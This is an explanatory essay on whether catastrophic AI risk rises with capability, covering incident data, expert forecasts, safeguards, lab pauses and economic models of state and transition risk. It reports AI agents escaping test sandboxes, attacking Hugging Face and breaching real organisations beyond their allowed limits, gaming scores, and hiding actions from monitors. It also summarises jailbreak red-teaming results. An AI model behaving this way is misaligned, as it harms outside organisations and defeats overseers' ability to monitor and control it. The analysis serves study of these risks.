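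The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have all suffered AI-assisted attacks recently, according to The Jakarta Post. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which lost some of its online services in late November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was an early assessment, not a completed forensic finding. Pension and benefit payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data.

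The absence of anything worse so far is good evidence against an immediate disaster but weak evidence about the annual risk. Even if that risk were 20%, there would be a 95% chance of no catastrophe in any three months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how some people doubt the warnings because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe.

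Cyberattacks track AI capability poorly over longer periods, as British incident counts show. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the figures for 2026, and the NCSC's annual reviews give those for the two previous years.

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
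| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in one year and fell by 60% in the next, while AI hacking ability grew in both. A sixfold annual rise in a test result therefore needn't produce anything close to a sixfold rise in serious incidents. The fall doesn't show that AI made Britain safer, because the figures include every kind of cyberattack, depend on whether victims report attacks and how the NCSC classifies them, and end just before AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September.

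### When the developers' own agents break in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

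METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers. Like the program in the boat-racing game, the agents were pursuing a slightly wrong goal, but they were capable enough to break into another company's systems.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three of the company's models entered the systems of real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

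Each incident required both a capable model and a mistake in the test environment. A model that couldn't hack would have done little with the same mistake, so capability did raise the danger. But agents told to break into computers are more likely than a writing assistant to break into the wrong ones, so we can't use these tests to estimate how often AI systems will attack outsiders in ordinary use.

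The incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April but became public only at the end of July. If companies search their records more carefully after one scandal, they may find more cases even when their agents are behaving no worse.

### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Several projects collect reports of harm from AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, includes everything from deepfakes to fatal car crashes. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* publishes yearly totals from it. The 2024 edition reported 123 incidents in 2023. The next edition reported 233 in 2024, a 56% increase. That percentage implies that the total for 2023 had grown to about 149 as people added older cases. Compared with the original 123, the increase would be 89%.

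The number of people using AI also grew. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If use of AI as a whole tripled over that period, the number of incidents per user fell by between a third and a half. This comparison is crude, because ChatGPT is only one product and many incidents don't involve chatbots, but it shows that the number of incidents can rise while each use becomes safer. Aviation researchers can calculate the risk per passenger because they know how many people board planes. AI has no equivalent public figure, and it isn't obvious whether the best one would count users, conversations or hours of work by agents.

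Even an accurate rate of small incidents might not help to predict a catastrophe. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from small ones because records of many earthquakes show that they become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. No comparable pattern is known for AI, and there is little reason to expect one to connect deepfakes with pandemics. Fake videos could double the number of incidents without changing the chance of mass death. And if a model made it much easier to engineer a plague, the number might not rise until someone used the model to do so.

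### What experts estimate

Surveys of experts can cover dangers that haven't caused incidents yet. The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about the long-run effects of human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Respondents giving at least a 10% chance |
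|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 38% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers expected human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, and the share of respondents who were worried fell. If researchers believed that faster progress brought proportionally more danger, we would expect both the estimate and the share to have risen.

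But the survey asked about the long run and gave no deadline, so the answer can stay the same even as the near-term risk rises. Suppose the whole 5% risk is spread evenly over the twenty years after human-level AI arrives. If the arrival date moves from 2060 to 2047, the total is still 5%, but the risk before 2060 rises from zero to about 3%.

A rise in the estimates would also have been ambiguous, because respondents might have learned something about the danger or might have been reacting to news coverage. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the median was 5% among respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. It was 10% among others asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control the AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't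 be more likely. This difference in wording doubled the median, which had not changed between surveys seven years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 tournament how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by each of several dates. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecast for each date and the average yearly hazard implied for the period since the previous date.

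| By the end of | Experts | Implied yearly hazard | Superforecasters | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.24% | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| 2100 | 12% | 0.15% | 2.13% | 0.03% |

Both groups expected the hazard to rise steeply after 2030, but neither expected it to keep growing exponentially. Their median answers imply a lower average hazard in the second half of the century than in the two decades before it, though individual members may not have held exactly this view. The pattern still suggests that people can take catastrophic AI risk seriously without expecting the hazard to keep rising with capability indefinitely.

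The experts' figure for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and further discussion doesn't seem to close such gaps. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought opposing experts together for months, but their views converged little. The concerned group finished with a median of 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%. Results from the institute's 2022 tournament don't show which side to trust, because people who expected a high risk were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected a low one.

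In a 2025 study of biological risk, the institute came closer to asking how the danger changes with AI capability. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but a test in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 already had.

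Taken literally, the experts' answers mean that this hazard had already increased fivefold. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, where o3 was one of the available models, AI gave novices at most modest help. Trained scientists may get more out of AI than novices do, so the fivefold estimate could still be right. Even so, the trial shows that a model's passing a written test is an unreliable sign that an attack has become easier.

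Some of the AI abilities that a catastrophe might require have risen steeply, especially hacking, and AI-assisted cyberattacks have recently increased. But no one can measure catastrophic risk directly, so the evidence doesn't show how fast it is growing.

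## Are safeguards improving as fast as capability?

Steeply rising hacking ability doesn't prove that the hazard is rising, because safeguards can improve too. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the harm a given capability can do, from the way a developer trains a model to vaccines and laws. When capability and safeguards are both improving,

growth of hazard = α × g − s

Here g is the number of times capability doubles in a year, and s is the number of times better safeguards halve the hazard in a year. As before, α sets how strongly the hazard responds to capability. The hazard is rising if the result is positive and falling if it is negative.

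Suppose capability doubles every four months, so g is 3, and α is 0.5. Without better safeguards, the hazard would double 1.5 times a year. The table starts from a made-up hazard of 1% a year and compares two rates of improvement in safeguards.

| | Safeguards halve the hazard once a year | Safeguards halve the hazard twice a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of hazard | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Meaning | Doubles every two years | Halves every two years |
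| Hazard in the tenth year | 23% | 0.04% |
| Cumulative risk over ten years | 53% | 3% |

Because s measures improvement in safeguards, a strong safeguard that never gets better isn't enough to keep the hazard down. One that blocks 90% of attacks lowers the hazard tenfold, but only once. If the hazard is doubling every two years, it will be back where it started in less than seven years.

Nobody has measured α or s for catastrophic risk. The available evidence is about particular safeguards, and much of it comes from the companies that built them.

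### Seven hours instead of ten minutes

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. AISI employs experts to look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, for models six months apart.

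That is more than five doublings in six months. METR's time horizon would double only one and a half times over the same period if it doubled every four months. But expert hours don't measure hazard. A seven-hour obstacle may put off someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly delay a group that has spent months planning an attack. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others may be able to reuse it until the developer notices. AISI's experts also got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

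The improvement is also uneven. According to Davies, it took five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. Open models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, and Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering. Safeguards of this kind therefore don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

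OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a similar gain in tests where people or programs try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The improvement would be smaller against attackers who keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI has other defences, such as stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

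### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI systems speed up safety research, s could rise along with g. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known alignment failures, which are ways AI systems fail to behave as people intend. These included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

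Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and then received the model's scores on several public tests. Chen and colleagues measured success as

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is a geometric mean across the tests, so a method that brings no improvement on one test scores zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were rejected.

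The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was probably partly due to luck.

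A safeguard can also reduce a failure without eliminating it. In two comparisons on sycophancy, agents with the full set of tools closed 23% and 29% of the gap. If the hazard were proportional to the remaining gap, closing 29% of the gap would offset one doubling of capability when α is 0.5. The next doubling would require closing 29% of the gap that was left.

Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which one model aligns a more capable one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% that the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training.

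These results cover failures that people already know how to measure. An agent has no score to improve if a failure is new, or so rare that no test detects it. The experiments also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

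Their most relevant warning is that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would take days instead of half an hour. More intelligent researchers can choose better experiments, but they still have to wait for the results, as in Luuk's simulations.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when nobody can reliably check alignment research, AI agents doing it could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents have no wish to deceive. A developer might then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. In that case, every published measure would wrongly show safeguards keeping up with capability.

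### What the pauses show

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance.

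OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and to extend its monitoring, which hadn't covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The company estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, which it had held back longer than the others.

Twenty-three days later, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

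In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model reportedly hadn't stayed reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time instead of doing its assigned task, while GPT-6 Astra had never tried. If GPT-6.1 was worse at respecting limits, alignment progress in one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

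One can see a pause as a safeguard doing its job. OpenAI found a problem, accepted a delay, and came back with better protection. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November safety statement. (Someone still has to give the order. In August OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and its staff then had up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm.)

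The pauses are also evidence that safeguards had fallen behind. In both August and September, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped, and the September escape happened under the rules it had introduced in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found further weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

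Both readings are right about those two pauses. OpenAI's safeguards were too weak when the pauses began, and stopping gave the company time to strengthen them. The decision on GPT-6.1 is a better sign, because OpenAI found the problem in an internal test before the public could use the model.

Pauses this short do little to change the balance between capability and safeguards. In the table's left-hand column, capability would have to double twice a year instead of three times to hold the hazard steady. A developer could achieve that by stopping all capability work for four months a year while safety work continued at full speed. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, and some of its other research continued.

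### Promises to stop

A company could tie capability to safeguards by promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy but dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If a careful company stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the most capable systems will then have worse safeguards. But a company that has to pause only when it is well ahead may seldom have to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

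Anthropic later slowed down anyway. In the same passage, Amodei announces that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. He says Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He also says no incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is stronger evidence than OpenAI's pauses that safeguards can determine the pace of development, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong.

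Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents. The article takes this as evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, but not that it was long enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

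Amodei has also introduced a rule that affects g more directly than s. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but can use it for safety research immediately. This gives safety work a small head start each time. However, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety, and work that makes a model more reliable can easily make it more useful too.

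OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers across the industry to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI says shared standards are needed partly because its September pause set it back against competitors, which is much the same problem that weakened Anthropic's pledge.

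If every leading developer followed such a rule, capability could grow only as fast as safeguards allowed. OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. But perplexity has no fixed relationship to danger, so someone would still have to judge how much protection a model at each level needs.

Outsiders would also have to check that companies were complying. As a start, OpenAI is giving four independent groups access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

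### Defences outside the laboratory

Many safeguards are outside AI companies' control. When someone discovers a flaw in a program, its developers have to write and publish a fix, and users have to install it. During its September pause, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, so they didn't publish a new version until after OpenAI contacted them. If AI's hacking ability doubles every four months, it quadruples during an eight-month delay.

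Vaccines have a similar bottleneck. In January 2020, Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome. Britain and the United States authorised their first vaccines about eleven months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people. AI could help design a vaccine for a new disease, but design was already much faster than testing.

Legislation is usually slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal had barely considered. Governments can act sooner under existing laws. California has already sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a "loss of control", though a court may take years to decide the case.

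Defences can lag behind AI capability without falling further behind. Suppose capability doubles every four months, and defences catch up with each level of capability eight months late. They will always be suited to systems a quarter as capable as the latest ones. The delay makes the hazard higher, but it doesn't make it grow. If the doubling time shrank to two months, the same delay would leave defences suited to systems one-sixteenth as capable. A feedback loop in AI research that shortened the doubling time would therefore widen the gap most for institutions that can't speed up.

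These outside defences need to be in place before open models catch up with closed ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, block their accounts or switch the model off, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones on its index. Its 2024 estimate, based on individual tests, was closer to a year. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are open.

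The hazard from open models could therefore grow even as closed models became safer. Suppose the hazard from closed models is 1% a year and halves every two years, while the hazard from open models is 0.1% a year and doubles every two years. The total falls from 1.1% to 0.6% over about three years, then rises to 3.2% by year ten, nearly all of it from open models. Someone who looked only at the first three years, or only at the best-protected companies, would conclude that safeguards were improving faster than capability.

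The lag before open models catch up does give defenders some time. OpenAI plans to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first, then give more defenders access so they can find and repair flaws. A repair that takes eight months to reach users, as Brotli's did, would arrive in time if open models lag by a year, but too late if they catch up in three months.

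## Does faster progress raise the total risk, or only bring it sooner?

A slower pace gives defenders more time to repair flaws before attackers can use them, but it also leaves everyone exposed for longer to dangers that already exist. Which effect matters more depends on where the danger comes from. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with distinguishing state risk from step risk, also called transition risk. State risk comes from being in a particular situation, so it builds up with the time spent there, just as the chance of an asteroid strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Step risk comes from moving into a new situation, such as trying an untested experiment. Moving faster can reduce state risk, as when a soldier runs across a field under fire, but it can increase step risk, as when someone hurries down a wet staircase.

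### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with pure state risk. In their simplest model the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which covers dangerous and protective inventions together. One can then add up the total hazard year by year or level by level:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A, and dA/dt is how fast technology is advancing. The left side adds up the hazard over time. The right side takes each level of technology and multiplies its hazard by the time spent there. Doubling the speed halves the time at every level, so it halves the total hazard.

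Suppose a civilisation spends twenty years at a level with a hazard of 0.1% a year, then twenty years at a level with a hazard of 1% a year, and then reaches a level with no hazard.

| | Cumulative risk after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Double speed | 1% | 10% | 10% |

Over the whole forty years, the faster path has half the risk of the slower one. But after the first twenty years it has five times the risk, so people living through it might well think at that point that speeding up had been a mistake.

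This reduction in risk depends on the danger ending. If the hazard doesn't fall towards zero, the total hazard is infinite and a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in this model acceleration either lowers the probability of catastrophe or leaves it at 100%. A permanent acceleration can even make an infinite total hazard finite.

Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because any constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard was probably lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If humanity repeated the century enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

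### Safety that improves with the calendar

Everything that affects the hazard has to speed up together for this result to hold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology can accelerate but safety can't:

hazard rate = A × x, where A = (1 + t)ᵏ and x = (1 + t)⁻²

The variable x is the share of the danger that remains after society's precautions. It falls to a quarter after one year and a ninth after two, however fast technology advances. This fall might represent laws and institutions improving at their own pace. The exponent k sets how fast technology grows. The total hazard is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

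| k | Total hazard | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 100% |

In this version, any permanent acceleration raises the risk unless catastrophe is already certain. Exponential growth of even 1% a year makes catastrophe certain, because it eventually outpaces any safety that improves this way.

### Safety that people buy

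Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model is at the other extreme, where society chooses how much to sacrifice for safety. It uses the formula from the start of this reference, hazard rate = c × Aᵅ × xᵝ, but x is now the share of potential consumption that people keep. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of their potential consumption to be safer. A planner chooses x at each moment, weighing consumption against survival.

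At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly and the future they stand to lose is less valuable than it will be later. The hazard therefore rises as technology advances. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner eventually starts giving up consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

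The hazard may still fall too slowly for the total risk to be finite. That depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling people's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The value falls to about 35% if γ is 1.5 and to a quarter if γ is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls over time in proportion to 1/t, which still adds up to infinity.

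They also assume that β is greater than α, so a society could lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all the proceeds of new technology on safety. If even that weren't enough, survival would require consumption to fall towards zero.

To illustrate the model, they set γ at 1.5, a central estimate in economics, and let technology grow by 2% a year. They start the model in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In this example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. More than 90% of the remaining total hazard comes after the peak, because in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year.

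If technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead, the world would skip a total hazard of about 0.011. That would multiply the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it by 0.7 percentage points from about 65%. The gain is small for ten years of progress, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is striking mainly because the chance of survival rises at all.

In the model, faster growth also leads people to buy more safety even before the extra wealth arrives, because people who expect to be much richer have more to lose.

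The same growth in technology can be too fast for survival in the calendar model and too slow in the planner model. Suppose technology grows roughly as t⁴, so that it becomes sixteen times as advanced when the elapsed time doubles. Survival requires an exponent below 1 in the calendar model, but above 5 in the planner model with its example values. To decide whether to speed up or slow down, we therefore need to know what makes safety improve as well as how quickly technology is growing.

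### Russian roulette

The danger may come from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of development, raised to a power z:

hazard rate = c × Aᵅ × speedᶻ

Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2ᶻ but halves the time needed to make the same amount of progress. If society's precautions don't change, the total hazard is therefore multiplied by 2ᶻ⁻¹. The table starts from a total hazard of 0.2, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 18%.

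| z | Total hazard at double speed | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 33% |

The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model has z equal to 1. Developing each new technology is like pulling the trigger of a partly loaded gun, and the odds of catastrophe on each pull don't depend on how quickly the technologies arrive. Faster progress then brings a catastrophe sooner without making it more likely. The only way to lower the risk is to stop developing new technologies. With γ above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops, because the benefits of further growth become too small to justify the risk.

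Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper. According to *AI acceleration* from Faster, please!, he found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because that benefit directly offsets the risk of death.

AI development could easily have a z above 1. Suppose a company trains twice as many models a year with the same safety staff. Each model gets half the scrutiny, and if that doubles the chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the yearly hazard quadruples. That makes z equal to 2. The company reaches the same capability in half the time, so its total hazard doubles. A z below 1 is possible if one precaution covers many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against accidents at any number of laboratories.

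Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a rational planner responds to faster development with more precautions. The threshold for z then rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the example values. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it treats all precautions like wastewater testing, whereas some, such as protective equipment, have to be bought again for each laboratory.

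State and transition risk can also occur together. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that the safest growth rate can then be finite, though it is always above zero while any state risk remains. Suppose that reaching some level of technology at today's pace involves a hazard of 0.02 from state risk and 0.08 from transition risk, with z at 2. At half the pace, each contributes 0.04, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08. At a quarter of the pace, the total is back to 0.10, four-fifths of it from state risk. If state risk instead contributed 0.08 at today's pace and transition risk 0.02, the safest pace would be twice today's. The abstract of the December 2025 version says that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner).

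### Does the danger ever end?

The case for speed assumes that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". In this view, modern technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but humanity can expect a much safer future if it survives. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have made similar claims.

For humanity to survive for a very long time, the annual risk of extinction would have to be very low. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the average annual risk would have to be about 1,400 times lower.

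David Thorstad argued in 2022 that supporters of the time of perils mostly assert it without defending it well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have "defended [it] surprisingly little", and offer their planner model as an economic reason to believe it. Thorstad had also criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, but they think the current version withstands his criticism. In that version, the hazard can fall even though technology directly makes the world more dangerous at every step. The fall depends on a rational planner continuing to buy safety and on those purchases working well enough. The model therefore shows how a time of perils could end, which is weaker than evidence that ours will.

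In an early draft from 2020, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner noted that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields diminishing returns.

If Thorstad's doubts are justified and the hazard never falls far enough, the speed of progress can't change the chance of eventual catastrophe, but it can change how long people have before it. With a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation lasts a thousand years on average. If it hurries to a level of technology with a permanent hazard of 1% a year, it lasts about a hundred years from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also recognise this possibility. An earlier catastrophe could prevent many generations from living, so the timing matters even if the total risk stays the same.

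### What changes when the technology is AI

*Faster, please!* applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risks. It concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". *2PM* extends the idea to business, advising executives that risk "is outrun".

This goes further than the paper does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Aschenbrenner had also warned that international competition could push countries to race through an intelligence explosion at extreme risk.

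Their model covers technology as a whole, so dangerous inventions, protective inventions and wealth all advance together. The current argument is about accelerating only AI. If AI capability doubles every four months, vaccine trials and court cases don't speed up at the same rate. Incomes don't grow that fast either, so the wealth that pays for safety in the model arrives much later than the danger.

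Policymakers can also change the order in which technologies arrive, for instance by funding defences against engineered diseases before anyone automates their design. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if transformative AI could come soon, doing this for several years could be quite valuable.

Whether faster progress raises the total risk depends heavily on what makes AI safer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous range of capability in two years and take another two years to cross it, after which the danger ends. With today's safeguards, the risk of catastrophe in that range would be 40% a year, but safety research steadily reduces it.

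| Time for safety research to halve the hazard | Cumulative risk at present speed | Cumulative risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 13% |
| 2 years | 25% | 21% |

Doubling the speed of AI progress halves the length of the dangerous period but starts it a year earlier, when safeguards are worse. This raises the total risk if safety research can halve the hazard in less than about 17 months, because the lost preparation then outweighs the shorter exposure. If halving the hazard takes longer than that, speeding up lowers the total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a halving time equivalent to about eight months, which would favour slowing down, but this figure has not been measured.

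The example also assumes that the amount of safety research done depends only on how much time passes. To the extent that more capable AI speeds up this research, faster progress reduces preparation by less, and the result moves back towards Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, objected that the argument for speed probably fails if the peak hazard is high enough, as it might be with AI. But in the pure state-risk model, a higher peak makes it more important to get past it quickly. The objection is much stronger if people can lower the peak before they reach it, which the commenter suggested doing by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

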